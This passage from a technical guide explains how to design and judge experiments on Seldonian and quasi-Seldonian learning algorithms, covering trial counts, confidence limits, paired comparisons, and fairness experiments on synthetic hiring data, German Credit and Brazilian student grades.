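None of the published experiments described so far runs nearly this many trials at a single data size. With 1,000 trials, the test would detect a rate of 0.06 about 36 per cent of the time. With 50 trials, it would do so about 8 per cent of the time, barely more than the false-alarm rate. Because the difference between the two rates is squared in the formula, big violations take far fewer trials to detect. About 150 trials are enough to tell 0.10 from 0.05.

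An experiment with 50 or 250 trials can detect an algorithm whose failure rate is far above δ, but not one whose rate is only slightly above it. That may be enough for a lender who chose δ = 0.05 as a round number and would accept 0.06. But showing that the t bound is "accurate" at some sample size takes thousands of trials.

### When few trials return a solution

The conditional failure rate is the share of returned solutions that are unsafe. Its denominator is smaller because it counts only the R trials that return a solution. The same intervals apply with R in place of K, but R is random and is smallest at small data sizes, where an unreliable bound is most likely to cause trouble.

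If 1,000 trials return about 50 solutions and none is unsafe, the joint failure rate (the chance that a trial returns an unsafe solution) is below 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The conditional failure rate (the chance that a returned solution is unsafe) is estimated from only those 50 or so solutions, so its upper limit is 5.8 per cent. If 50 trials return five solutions, all safe, that limit rises to 45 per cent, although the failure plot shows zero in both cases.

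To show that the conditional rate is below 5 per cent, the experimenter needs at least 59 solutions, all of them safe. If one trial in ten returns a solution, getting 59 takes about 590 trials on average, and the experimenter needs about 720 trials to be 95 per cent sure of getting that many. The experimenter can instead keep running trials until 59 solutions have arrived. This is legitimate because the stopping point depends on the number of solutions, not on whether they are safe.

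Solution rates are easier to estimate when they are not close to 0 or 100 per cent. At a solution rate of 80 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points with 1,000 trials and 11 points with 50. An algorithm that returned a solution in all 50 trials could still have a solution rate as low as 94 per cent, for the same reason that an algorithm with no observed failures could still have a failure rate above zero.

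### Giving every algorithm the same datasets

Experimenters usually want to compare algorithms as well as measure each one. If two algorithms run on different datasets, one may look better only because its data were more favorable. Running both on the same datasets removes much of this noise. Simulation researchers call this technique common random numbers.

Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, explain the gain with the formula for the variance of a difference. If A and B are the results of the two algorithms in one trial,

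Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The covariance is zero with separate datasets but usually positive with shared ones, which reduces the variance of the difference. If each algorithm's accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across datasets, and the correlation between the two accuracies is 0.9, the variance of the difference is 18 with separate datasets and 1.8 with shared ones. Sharing datasets therefore gives the same precision with a tenth of the trials.

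The covariance can also be negative. *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers* reports simulations of an inventory system in which the technique increased the variance. According to Glasserman and Yao, the technique works best when the two systems respond to input changes in the same direction. Two versions of the line-fitting problem could break that condition, one with only an upper limit on error and the other with only a lower limit. A dataset in which errors happen to look small makes an algorithm more likely to return an unsafe line in the first version and less likely in the second.

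The simplest way to give every algorithm the same data is to save each dataset to a file. The Seldonian Toolkit stores one resampled dataset per trial in a folder next to the results for each model. Reusing a random seed is riskier, because later datasets may not match if one algorithm draws more random numbers than another.

When two algorithms are tested on the same datasets, their failure counts can be compared with McNemar's test, which *Physical AI* also suggests for matched robot trials. The test uses only the datasets on which exactly one algorithm fails. Suppose that in 1,000 trials A fails on 50 datasets and B on 35, and that 30 of these are the same datasets. Then A alone fails on 20 and B alone on 5. If the algorithms were equally safe, each of those 25 failures would be equally likely to be A's or B's, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would have a probability of about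 0.4 per cent. An analysis that ignored the pairing would compare failure rates of 5 per cent and 3.5 per cent and give a probability near 10 per cent, which most people would call inconclusive.

With this coin-toss version, the result can reach the 5 per cent level only if the two algorithms' outcomes differ on at least six datasets. If they differ on exactly six, all six must favour the same algorithm. In the 50-trial loan experiment, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm failed on none of the datasets, so a rival that failed on six would be detectably less safe. Bowyer and colleagues found that ordinary paired intervals are too narrow in small samples, and they prefer a Bayesian interval that accounts for the pairing. This interval is a good option for estimating the size of the difference.

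The same idea applies to different data sizes within one trial. The datasets in a trial are nested, so comparing UMass Amherst's solution rates at 1,024 and 2,048 points is also a paired comparison. The experimenter can count the trials that switched from NSF to a solution and those that switched from a solution to NSF.

Neighbouring points on a curve can be strongly dependent because each dataset contains the one before it. With the 15 data sizes in the loan experiment, each dataset makes up about 61 per cent of the next. If a trial has misleading rows near the top, the algorithm may return an unsafe model at several sizes in a row, so three raised points on the failure curve may all come from the same two or three trials. The interval at any single data size is still valid because the trials there are independent, but the experimenter can't pool all 750 runs of the loan experiment and claim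 a limit of 3/750.

When nothing has failed, a valid way to combine the results from the 15 sizes is to count a trial as failed if the algorithm returned an unsafe model at any size. None of the 50 trials failed in this sense, so the chance of failing at one or more sizes is below 5.8 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The failure rate at each size can't be higher than that chance, so the limit covers all 15 sizes at once.

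### Checking many data sizes and constraints

UMass Amherst's experiment has 12 data sizes and two constraints, so there are 24 failure rates to compare with δ. If every true rate were exactly δ and each test had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, 24 independent tests would have a 71 per cent chance of producing at least one. The datasets are nested, which makes the tests dependent and lowers this figure by an amount that is hard to estimate. True failure rates well below δ lower it much further.

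Many readers don't run a statistical test and just check whether the curve crosses the dotted line that the Seldonian Toolkit draws at δ. With 50 trials and δ = 0.05, three or more failures put a point above the line. An algorithm with a true failure rate of 4 per cent meets its guarantee but will still be above the line at about one in three data sizes, while an algorithm with a true failure rate of 8 per cent will be below the line at more than one in five.

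How to correct for many checks depends on the claim. To claim that an algorithm breaks its guarantee somewhere, the experimenter can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of checks. With 24 checks and a permitted rate of 5 per cent, the rate for each test is 0.05/24, or about 0.2 per cent. The correction is valid no matter how the results depend on each other, so nested datasets only make it more cautious than necessary.

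The opposite claim, that the failure rate is below δ at every size and for every constraint, needs no correction if the experimenter requires all 24 upper limits to be below δ. If any true rate is δ or more, its upper limit has at most a 5 per cent chance of being below δ, so the chance that all 24 are below δ is also at most 5 per cent. The same reasoning applies to the safety test with several constraints. The chance of a false claim may exceed 5 per cent if the experimenter drops the data sizes that did badly.

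Publishing the 24 upper limits themselves, with 95 per cent confidence that they are all correct together, does require the correction. It adds surprisingly few trials, raising the number of clean trials needed to bring every limit below 0.05 from 59 to 121.

Comparing the average accuracy of several algorithms raises the same problem, and established procedures address it, such as Dunnett's method for comparing many systems with one control. *Using Common Random Numbers and Control Variates in Multiple-Comparison Procedures* proposes versions that take advantage of shared random inputs.

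Checking the results repeatedly also gives an algorithm more chances to pass by luck. Suppose an experimenter passes an algorithm if it has no failures in 59 trials, but continues to 93 trials if there is one failure and to 124 if there is a second. Each stopping point is valid if chosen in advance, but using them one after another passes an algorithm with a true failure rate of 0.05 about 9 per cent of the time. The experimenter can avoid this by fixing K beforehand or using a test designed for early stopping. *Physical AI* mentions a sequential test for robot policies that saves up to 32 per cent of the trials without increasing the error rates.

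### A worked design for δ = 0.05

A lender wants to test a quasi-Seldonian loan algorithm at ten data sizes and compare it with logistic regression. The algorithm has one constraint, with δ = 0.05.

The lender fixes K at 1,000 trials per data size and writes down the criteria for each verdict before running any trials. The algorithm passes if it returns at most 38 unsafe models at every data size, since 38 is the largest count whose exact 95 per cent upper limit is below 0.05. It has broken its guarantee if it returns 70 or more at any size. The threshold of 70 includes the correction for ten checks, because a count that high has a probability below 0.005 when the true rate is 0.05. Any other result is inconclusive. The next table gives the chance of each verdict at a single data size.

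| True joint failure rate | Chance of 38 or fewer | Chance of 70 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | over 99% | under 1% |
| 3% | 94% | under 1% |
| 4% | 41% | under 1% |
| 5% | 4% | under 1% |
| 6% | under 1% | about 10% |
| 8% | under 1% | 89% |

An algorithm with a failure rate around 2 per cent will almost certainly pass at all ten sizes, and one at 8 per cent will probably be caught. An algorithm at 6 per cent will most likely get an inconclusive result, and the lender has to accept that or run several thousand trials.

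The lender draws and saves 1,000 datasets of the largest size. Each smaller dataset is the first part of a saved one, and both algorithms get the same datasets. The lender chooses one data size in advance for the main comparison with logistic regression, such as the number of records it actually has. It applies McNemar's test at that size.

At the smallest data sizes, the algorithm may return a model in only 5 per cent of the 1,000 trials, which leaves about 50 models for estimating the conditional failure rate. The lender can draw extra datasets at those sizes until there are 59 models, which should take about 1,200 trials in all. The lender still judges the joint rate on the first 1,000 trials. For every data size, the lender publishes K, R and U with exact intervals, so readers can work out whichever rate they need.

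This comes to 20,000 training runs, plus the extra ones. Runs in different trials are independent, so the lender can spread them across all its processors. If that is still too much computation, a smaller plan should allow a few failures. An algorithm with a true rate of 1 per cent has only a 55 per cent chance of getting through 59 trials without a failure. With 124 trials and two failures allowed, it passes 87 per cent of the time. An algorithm with a true rate of 4 per cent needs about 2,700 trials at a single data size to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that its rate is below 5 per cent.

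## Synthetic problems with a known truth

The cleanest way to test a Seldonian algorithm is to generate data from a distribution the experimenter has specified. Every trial can then use entirely new rows, and the experimenter can calculate g for any returned solution or estimate it from as many further rows as the computer can produce.

### Fitting a line with limits on its error

In the line-fitting problem, UMass Amherst draws each input x from a standard normal distribution and sets the output to x plus standard normal noise. The best line has slope 1 and intercept 0, and its mean squared error is 1, the variance of the noise. For any line,

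mean squared error = 1 + (slope − 1)² + intercept².

The two constraints, each with δ = 0.1, require an error between 1.25 and 2.0. A line is therefore safe if (slope − 1)² + intercept² is between 0.25 and 1. On a graph of slope against intercept, the safe lines form a ring around the best line. The one solution printed in UMass Amherst's *Candidate Selection* has an intercept of about 0.584 and a slope of about 1.056, so its true error is 1.345 and it is safe. Ordinary least squares converges to the centre of the ring, where the error is too low, so it often breaks the lower limit.

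UMass Amherst evaluated each line on about 6.5 million new points instead of using this formula, because most problems don't have one. At the smallest data sizes, the algorithm returned nothing because the margin was too wide. With 32 points, the safety data contain 19, and the doubled margin that candidate selection uses is typically more than 1, while the permitted range is only 0.75 wide.

### Why the solution rate stops near 80 per cent

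Oddly, the solution rate levels off near 80 per cent. With 65,536 points, the largest data size, a safe line in the middle of the ring would pass the safety test almost every time. The algorithm keeps failing because candidate selection looks for the line with the lowest error among those it predicts will pass.

Let n be the number of safety points and σ the standard deviation of a line's squared errors, which is about 1.75 near the lower limit. To pass, the candidate must have an average squared error on the safety data at least one margin above 1.25, where the margin is 1.28σ/√n. Candidate selection doubles the margin, so it picks a line whose average on the candidate data is two margins above 1.25, one more than the line needs to pass.

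Chance can use up the spare margin, because both averages are noisy. UMass Amherst's split puts 40 per cent of the rows in the candidate data and 60 per cent in the safety data, so the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages is

σ√(1/n + 1.5/n) ≈ 1.58σ/√n.

The spare margin is 1.28/1.58 = 0.81 of these standard deviations, and a normal variable exceeds its mean by less than that 79 per cent of the time. The solution rate does not depend on the data size, because more data shrink the margin and the noise in the same proportion.

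UMass Amherst describes it as an open question whether this algorithm's solution rate approaches 100 per cent as the data grow. It has proved that the rate does so for a similar algorithm when some solution has every g below zero. The calculation suggests that this algorithm's rate does not, at least if the search always finds the best candidate by its own criterion. The calculation relies on normal approximations, so it isn't a proof.

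The multiplier on the margin sets the level at which the solution rate plateaus. Without doubling, the rate would be 50 per cent, and with tripling about 95 per cent. Each extra margin adds about 0.09 to the error of the returned line at 1,024 points and 0.01 at 65,536, so tripling looks worthwhile when data are plentiful. A multiplier that grew slowly with m would push the solution rate towards 100 per cent while the added error shrank to zero.

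### Why failures fall so far below δ

The same calculation gives a failure rate of roughly 0.1 per cent, a hundredth of δ. For a candidate to be unsafe, its true error must be below 1.25 even though its average on the candidate data was two margins above that, which happens on about 1.8 per cent of datasets. The safety test passes 10 per cent of unsafe candidates exactly at the limit and fewer of those further from it, for an average of about 5 per cent.

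The observed peak of 0.5 per cent is higher than 0.1 per cent, but it is the largest of many noisy estimates. Squared errors are also skewed enough to make the t bound less accurate at small sample sizes.

δ limits the failure rate in the worst case, where every dataset leads to a candidate that is barely unsafe. A sensible search rarely comes close to this worst case. Even without the doubled margin, about 15 per cent of candidates would be unsafe and the failure rate would be about 0.6 per cent. Most of the safety in this experiment came from the choice of candidate, so the low failure rate provides little evidence about the bound.

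The algorithm's caution makes it miss solutions. When data are scarce, the margins are too wide for any line to pass, and even when data are plentiful, the algorithm returns NSF on a fifth of datasets. Splitting the data makes the scarcity worse, because rows used for the search can't narrow the margin in the test. *SNPL* (2025) describes a policy-learning method that avoids the split by adding noise to the selection. It reports much better rates of detecting safe improvements on a problem of personalising text messages at a consumer technology company.

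### Predicting the aptitude of job applicants

Thomas and colleagues built their synthetic hiring problem to show that ordinary regression can be unfair even when nothing is wrong with the data. Applicants belong to group A or group B with equal probability. Aptitude is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups and a mean of 1 in group A and −1 in group B. Résumé quality is aptitude plus standard normal noise. The algorithm must fit a line that predicts a new applicant's aptitude from résumé quality, without access to the applicant's group.

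The measure of discrimination, d, is the average prediction error (prediction minus aptitude) in group A minus the average prediction error in group B. The constraint is |d| ≤ 0.1, with δ = 0.05. Because the distribution is known, d has a simple formula:

d = 2 × (slope − 1).

Only lines with a slope between 0.95 and 1.05 are fair. The most accurate line has a slope of 2/3, which gives d = −0.67, so it underrates group A relative to group B. Raising the slope to 0.95 makes the line fair but increases the mean squared error from 0.67 to 0.91, and no amount of data removes this increase.

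The experiment compared a strict version of the Seldonian algorithm, which uses Hoeffding's inequality, with a version that uses t bounds. The baselines were ordinary least squares and regression with a discrimination penalty at several weights. Thomas and colleagues published the results twice, with different data requirements.

| | 2017 version | 2019 version |
|---|---|---|
| Trials per data size | 2,000 | 200 |
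| Applicants needed by the Hoeffding version | about 500,000 | about 300,000 |
| Applicants needed by the t version | about 1,500 | about 10,000 |
| Unfair lines from the Hoeffding version | none | none |
| Failure rate of the t version | below 0.05 | below 0.05 |

"Needed" here means needed to return a solution more than half the time. The 2017 figure of 1,500 applicants seems inconsistent with the algorithm as printed. With that many, the safety data contain 600 pairs and the t margin for a fair line is about 0.11, so the bound would exceed 0.1 even if the estimated discrimination were zero. With the 2019 figure of 10,000 applicants, the margin is about 0.04 and a fair line can pass, so the 2019 figure is the one to use. The Hoeffding version needs 30 times as much data as the t version by the 2019 figures, and over 300 times as much by the 2017 ones.

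The Hoeffding version's guarantee holds exactly here only if the experimenter truncates the data, because Hoeffding's inequality requires values within a known range and normal distributions are unbounded.

The baselines' failure rates appear only as curves, but we can estimate them from the formula for d. Least squares is almost always unfair, because even with 100 applicants its slope would have to be about six standard errors above its usual value to reach 0.95. A penalty strong enough to force the discrimination in the training sample to zero does better. The true d then varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 2/√m, so the line is unfair in 62 per cent of trials with 100 applicants and 11 per cent with 1,000.

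The t version starts returning solutions regularly at about 10,000 applicants, and with that many the same penalised regression would almost never be unfair. An employer who knew this could rely on the penalty, but the calculation depends on a distribution that only the experimenter knows.

### Judging a solution near the limit

When there is no formula for g, the experimenter must estimate it from a finite evaluation sample, and some solutions will land on the wrong side of zero. Suppose that g is an average plus a constant, as it is for a limit on mean squared error. With N evaluation points, the estimate is approximately normal around the true g with standard error σ/√N. The chance of misjudging a solution is therefore about

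Φ(−|g|√N / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. A solution with g far from zero is almost never misjudged. One with g = 0 is safe by definition, but the estimate calls it unsafe half the time, however large N is.

No sample size can settle every case, so the experimenter has to choose a margin η and accept errors inside it. To judge a solution at distance η or more correctly at least 97.5 per cent of the time requires

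N ≥ (1.96σ / η)².

For the line-fitting problem, with σ = 1.75, this gives:

| Margin η in mean squared error | Evaluation points needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 1,200 |
| 0.01 | about 118,000 |
| 0.001 | about 11.8 million |

UMass Amherst's 6.5 million points correspond to a margin of about 0.0013.

This precision matters because, in both synthetic problems, the objective pushes the returned solutions towards the limit as the data grow. Thomas and colleagues note that their regression algorithms converge to lines with discrimination just under the permitted amount. They also offer a variant that keeps the safety test and adds a penalty on discrimination to the objective. In the 2017 experiment, this variant returned solutions as often as the plain t version.

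In the line-fitting problem, the typical distance from the lower limit is two margins, or about 0.18 at 1,024 points and 0.02 at 65,536. This distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so the evaluation sample has to grow in proportion to m to keep evaluation error equally small relative to it. UMass Amherst's rule of using a hundred times the largest training set makes the sample large enough. At the largest size, evaluation error would mislabel a safe returned line as unsafe in only about one trial in 10,000, and an unsafe one as safe about as often.

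A smaller evaluation sample would make the failure rate look too high, because many more of the returned lines are just inside the limit than just outside it. If the experimenter judged each line on only as many points as the algorithm was trained on, the apparent failure rate would be about 0.8 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, and someone might mistake evaluation errors for failures of the algorithm.

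The distortion can be harder to notice if every trial uses the same evaluation points, because a sample with unusually small noise makes every line look too accurate. As a precaution, the experimenter can report how many returned solutions have an estimated g within two standard errors of zero. If there are more than a handful, the experimenter should judge those solutions again on a larger sample.

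When a constraint compares two groups, the size of the smaller group usually limits how precisely the difference can be measured. If a lender wants to measure a difference in approval rates to within 0.01 and one group makes up 2 per cent of applicants, a random evaluation sample needs roughly half a million people. In a synthetic problem, the experimenter can avoid needing such a large sample by generating extra members of the small group.

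### What a synthetic problem leaves untested

A synthetic experiment tests the algorithm on a distribution the experimenter chose. Thomas and colleagues gave their two groups equal numbers of applicants, recorded everyone's aptitude without bias and evaluated the lines on the same population that supplied the training data. These choices isolate one cause of unfairness, the conflict between accuracy and the constraint. The experiment does not test how the algorithm performs with a small minority group, biased records or a population that changes after training.

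The choice of distribution can also make a t bound look more reliable than it is. Averages of normal values are exactly normal, and averages of squared normal errors quickly become close to normal. Suppose instead that a lender's constraint is that the average loss per loan must be at most $10. Almost every loan loses nothing, but one in 10,000 loses $200,000, so the true average is $20 and the lending rule is unsafe. A safety set of 4,000 loans has a 67 per cent chance of containing none of the big losses. The sample's average loss and spread are then both zero, so the t test passes the rule. An algorithm that never returned an unsafe solution on the line-fitting problem could still make this error.

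An experimenter can write such a distribution and test on it. A good synthetic study would include cases chosen to break the approximation, such as rare large losses or very small groups. But judging how often these cases occur, and how severe they are, requires knowledge of real data.

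## Resampling one real dataset

With a real dataset, an experimenter can test an algorithm on data that has real small groups, skewed values and correlations, without inventing a distribution. But one dataset allows only one trial, and nobody knows the true g of the resulting solution. The Experiments library, the part of the Seldonian Toolkit that runs repeated trials, avoids both problems by treating the dataset as if it were the whole population.

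### How the Experiments library makes its trials

Let the real dataset, called the base dataset, have N rows. With K trials, the procedure in the Seldonian Toolkit's overview has four steps:

1. Draw N rows from the base dataset at random with replacement, keeping each person's features, label and group together. Save them as the dataset for one trial, and repeat until there are K datasets.
2. For each data size, take the first part of every trial's dataset. At a fraction of 0.1, a trial with 1,000 rows supplies its first 100.
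3. Run the whole algorithm on those rows, including the split into candidate data and safety data.
4. If the algorithm returns a solution, calculate its performance and its g on all N rows of the base dataset.

This procedure defines a resampled population in which every row of the base dataset is equally likely. A model's positive rate for men in that population equals its positive rate for men in the file, so the library can calculate g exactly, even from a file of 1,000 rows. The file may still not represent the people who later apply to a lender.

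The library draws rows with replacement, so each row in a trial is an independent draw from the resampled population, as Hoeffding's inequality requires. The same person may appear several times in a trial, even in both the candidate data and the safety data. The safety test remains valid because the safety data are drawn independently of the candidate data used in the search.

The Seldonian Toolkit's code reference calls the ground truth a "held out" dataset, which is misleading when the ground truth is the base dataset, since every training row comes from that dataset.

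### The German credit experiment

The Seldonian Toolkit's developers used this procedure in their loan experiment with the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 people by 20 attributes. One attribute combines sex with marital status, so they reduced it to male or female. After they turned the categories into columns of zeros and ones, the data had 59 features.

The constraint uses a definition of fairness called disparate impact, which compares the positive rates (PR) of two groups as a ratio:

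min(PR(men) / PR(women), PR(women) / PR(men)) ≥ 0.9, with δ = 0.05.

In the usual form, g is 0.9 minus the smaller ratio. A positive prediction here means high risk, so the constraint limits how unequally the model rates men and women as high risk. If the model rates 30 per cent of men and 28 per cent of women as high risk, the ratio is 0.93 and the model is safe. If the rate for women is 26 per cent instead, the ratio is 0.87 and the model is unsafe.

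Candidate selection uses 40 per cent of the rows, and the safety test uses the other 60 per cent. The search starts from an ordinary logistic regression and takes 1,500 gradient steps, adjusting the weight on the constraint as it goes. According to the code version of the Seldonian Toolkit's tutorial, the search then chooses the step with the lowest loss among those whose predicted upper bound on g is zero or less. The safety test uses a bound based on Student's t-distribution.

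The developers spaced the 15 data sizes evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 row to 1,000. Ten of them have fewer than 100 rows, so two thirds of the 750 runs gave the algorithm very little data.

They ran the same trials with three other models: logistic regression without constraints, Fairlearn at four settings of its fairness limit, and a random classifier that gives everyone a 50 per cent chance of being high risk. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm needed the most data to return a solution, and even with 1,000 rows it sometimes returned NSF. It never returned an unsafe model, and its log loss approached that of logistic regression as the data neared 1,000 rows. Logistic regression and Fairlearn returned models with much less data, but logistic regression broke the constraint "quite often", as did Fairlearn at all four settings.

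The random classifier always returned a solution and never broke the constraint, but its log loss stays at ln 2, or about 0.69, however much data it gets. A method can therefore have perfect solution and failure curves without learning anything, so an evaluation also needs the performance curve.

### Solutions missing from tiny datasets

At the smallest sizes, logistic regression and Fairlearn sometimes return nothing because training stops with an error when a resample contains only one of the two labels. If 30 per cent of the base dataset is high risk, this happens in about 25 per cent of resamples with four rows, 8 per cent with seven and 2 per cent with eleven.

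The quasi-Seldonian algorithm, by contrast, returns NSF when no candidate passes. Safe models exist at every data size, though the developers' conclusion that Seldonian algorithms often need more than 1,000 rows may be true of useful models. A model that gives everyone the same probability has a ratio of exactly 1, so its g is −0.1. Its predictions have no spread, so it passes a t test once the safety data contain a few men and a few women. If the algorithm returns NSF with 100 rows, its search did not select such a model.

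A search that found such models would raise the solution rate at small sizes, but the extra solutions would be little better than the random classifier, so NSF may be more helpful to a lender. For example, if 30 per cent of people are high risk, predicting 0.3 for everyone gives a log loss of 0.61.

### Probabilities and decisions

The developers explain that the random classifier never breaks the constraint because its positive rate is 0.5 for every person. This implies that the toolkit averages predicted probabilities instead of counting yes-or-no predictions. If the classifier had assigned yes or no by coin toss to each of 1,000 people, half of them men, the ratio would have fallen below 0.9 in about one trial in ten.

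This matters to a lender who turns probabilities into decisions. Suppose a model gives every man a 0.4 chance of being high risk, half the women 0.1 and the other half 0.7. The average is 0.4 for both sexes, so the ratio of the averages is 1. But a lender who rejects everyone above 0.5 would reject half the women and none of the men. The lender needs a constraint on the decisions, and the experiment should also evaluate solutions by their decisions. According to the documentation for the Seldonian Toolkit's *experiments.generate_plots.SupervisedPlotGenerator*, users can supply their own function for evaluating g on the ground truth.

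According to Seldonian Toolkit's *experiments.experiments.FairlearnExperiment*, the toolkit evaluates Fairlearn on predicted class labels rather than probabilities. Fairlearn can also return several weighted predictors, and the toolkit uses the weights to decide how many rows each predictor handles. The measured g then depends on which people go to which predictor, so it isn't exact even though the base dataset is the whole population. These differences could explain part of the gap between the failure curves. They can't explain why logistic regression also failed often, if the toolkit evaluates it on probabilities like the quasi-Seldonian algorithm.

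### Using Fairlearn's definition of fairness

Fairlearn was also trained on a slightly different constraint in the first comparison. It compares one group's positive rate with the overall rate, whereas the toolkit compared men with women directly. The Seldonian Toolkit's developers therefore ran the experiment again with a constraint closer to Fairlearn's:

min(PR(men) / PR, PR / PR(men)) ≥ 0.9,

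where PR without a group is the positive rate for everyone.

The threshold is still 0.9, but the new constraint is considerably looser because the overall rate includes the men. With equal numbers of men and women, a model that rates 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women as high risk has an overall rate of 45 per cent. Comparing men with everyone gives 45/50 = 0.9, which just passes, while the original ratio is 40/50 = 0.8. If 70 per cent of the people are men and their rate stays at 50 per cent, the rate for women can fall to about 33 per cent before the model fails, an original ratio of 0.67.

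The results hardly changed. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm again needed more data and returned safe models, while Fairlearn's models were frequently unsafe. This experiment provides better evidence against Fairlearn than the first did, because the mismatch between definitions no longer explains its failures.

A third version used equalized odds, which compares the errors a model makes for each group. It required the gap between groups in false positive rates plus the gap in false negative rates to be at most 0.2. Summarizing all the experiments, the developers report frequent violations by logistic regression and Fairlearn, but only "for some definitions of fairness".

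### Whether the trials validate the guarantee

The developers call the quasi-Seldonian guarantee "validated" because the algorithm never violated the constraint on the ground truth in 50 trials. This claim is too strong, because 50 trials without a violation still put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 5.8 per cent, which is above δ.

The zeros at small data sizes also provide little evidence about the safety test, because the search can end without finding a model it predicts will pass. The algorithm then has no candidate to test.

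Running more trials would have taken little time. The developers report that the full script, with all the models, takes 5 to 10 minutes on a laptop using seven processors. The nine extra trials needed for a limit below 5 per cent would have added a minute or two, and 1,000 trials would have taken two or three hours.

### Predicting students' grades

Thomas and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 43,303 students from Brazil. Their classifiers used nine entrance exam scores to predict whether a student's grade point average (GPA) over the first three semesters would be at least 3.0. They tested five definitions of fairness between men and women, each with δ = 0.05:

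| Definition | What it compares | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Ratio of positive rates | At least 0.8 |
| Demographic parity | Difference in positive rates | At most 0.15 |
| Equal opportunity | Difference in false negative rates | At most 0.2 |
| Equalized odds | Differences in false negative and false positive rates | At most 0.35 |
| Predictive equality | Difference in false positive rates | At most 0.2 |

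A positive prediction means a GPA of 3.0 or more, so a false negative is a student who earned at least 3.0 but was predicted to earn less. None of the classifiers used the student's sex to make predictions.

The disparate impact ratio has no simple unbiased estimate, so the Seldonian algorithms calculate a confidence interval for each group's positive rate, then bound the ratio by the worst value consistent with both intervals. Suppose a classifier gives positive predictions to 50 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women in the safety data, so the observed ratio is 0.9, and each of the four interval ends gets a quarter of δ. Showing that the true ratio is at least 0.8 then takes about 1,600 students of each sex with a t bound, or about 2,800 with Hoeffding's inequality.

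On this dataset, the strict version needs less than twice as much data as the version using the t bound, compared with 30 times as much in the synthetic hiring problem. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest spread possible within the range. Yes-or-no predictions split close to 50 per cent have almost that much spread, so the t bound gains little by measuring the actual spread. It would gain more if nearly all the predictions were the same.

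### How the grade experiment made its trials

In the supplement to their paper, Thomas and colleagues describe a different procedure from the toolkit's. They ran 250 trials at each data size. In each trial, they drew a training set without replacement and then drew a larger evaluation set from the remaining students. The training set could therefore include at most 21,651 of the 43,303 students.

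The Seldonian Toolkit's overview, which reprints one of the resulting plots, instead says the ground truth came from bootstrap resampling of the original dataset. The supplement is the more direct source, but Thomas and colleagues released their data and code, so readers can check which account is right.

The supplement's procedure evaluates each model on students it did not train on, but the measured g still has sampling error. With 21,652 evaluation students, half of them women, the standard error of a difference in positive rates is up to about 0.007. A classifier with a true difference of 0.14 is safe under the limit of 0.15, but about 7 per cent of such evaluations would label it unsafe.

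### Results for the student classifiers

Thomas and colleagues compared a Seldonian and a quasi-Seldonian algorithm with five standard linear classifiers, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, a method that limits the covariance between a person's group and the model's predictions. Covariance is easier to optimise than the disparate impact ratio, but no simple formula converts a ratio of 0.8 into a limit on covariance, so the researchers tried limits of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0.

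The failure rates of both Seldonian algorithms stayed below 5 per cent for all five definitions. The standard classifiers were typically unfair at every data size. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints were fair in some settings, but each broke the limit for some definitions and data sizes.

Some of those comparisons put Fairness Constraints and Fairlearn at a disadvantage. Fairness Constraints targets only disparate impact, and the version of Fairlearn in the experiment could enforce only demographic parity and equalized odds. For the other three definitions, Thomas and colleagues set Fairlearn to enforce equalized odds as a substitute. Even on definitions they were built for, both methods often returned unfair models when trained on small datasets. Fairlearn can estimate how unfair its model might be, but it doesn't withhold the model if the estimate is too high.

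Thomas and colleagues published the accuracy and solution rates as curves. In the caption, they report that the Seldonian algorithms returned solutions with a reasonable amount of data and without significant losses of accuracy. In the supplement, they acknowledge that accuracy and solution rates were low in some cases, and that accuracy became comparable to that of the best alternatives with enough data. The supplement's account is more useful to someone with a small dataset.

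With 250 trials at each data size, an algorithm can fail up to six times (2.4 per cent) and still have an exact upper confidence limit below 5 per cent. An observed failure rate between 2.4 and 5 per cent is below the dotted line on the plot, but it is too high to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below δ.

### Repeating the grade experiment with the toolkit

The Seldonian Toolkit's developers later repeated the experiment with their own software, aiming to reproduce its general trends. They list four differences from the original:

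- They ran only the quasi-Seldonian algorithm, because the toolkit did not support the strict version.
- They used version 0.7.0 of Fairlearn in place of version 0.2.0, which did not work with the version of Python they needed.
- Candidate selection used gradient descent on a logistic regression, where Thomas and colleagues had used a black-box search over linear classifiers.
- They ran 50 trials at each data size instead of 250.

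There is also a difference they don't list. Their limit for demographic parity is 0.2, while the supplement gives 0.15.

The main result still held. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm needed more data than any other model, and it was the only one that satisfied all five definitions at every data size.

The new version needed slightly less data than the original to reach its best accuracy and a solution rate of 1.0. The developers think the new search method is the likely reason. For demographic parity, the looser limit could also have reduced the data needed, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. A classifier with a true difference of 0.10 is 0.05 below the old limit and 0.10 below the new one. Doubling that distance cuts the data needed to about a quarter, because the margin in the safety test shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

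Fairlearn's results changed more. In the original experiment, its models never reached the best accuracy, while the newer version came close to it with almost any amount of data. The newer version still broke the fairness constraints, especially disparate impact, which it violated with high probability at most data sizes. The 2019 results are out of date on Fairlearn's accuracy, but the repeated experiment supports the finding that its models can be unfair.

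The disparate impact result may partly reflect the settings. To match the original experiment, the developers trained Fairlearn with limits of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0. In the loan tutorial, they enforced disparate impact through a lower limit on a ratio. If they did the same here, the first two settings would allow one group's positive rate to be as low as a hundredth or a tenth of the other group's, which is hardly a constraint. A setting of 0.8 or 0.9 would have been a better test.

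### Deciding between more data, a looser constraint and a better search

If a user keeps getting NSF, the Seldonian Toolkit's developers suggest first trying to improve the search, with more gradient steps or different learning rates, and then considering whether there are too few data or the constraint is too strict. The three curves can help narrow down the cause.

| Pattern in the curves | Likely explanation | What to try |
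|---|---|---|
| Solution rate is low but rising at the user's data size | The margin in the safety test is too wide | More data |
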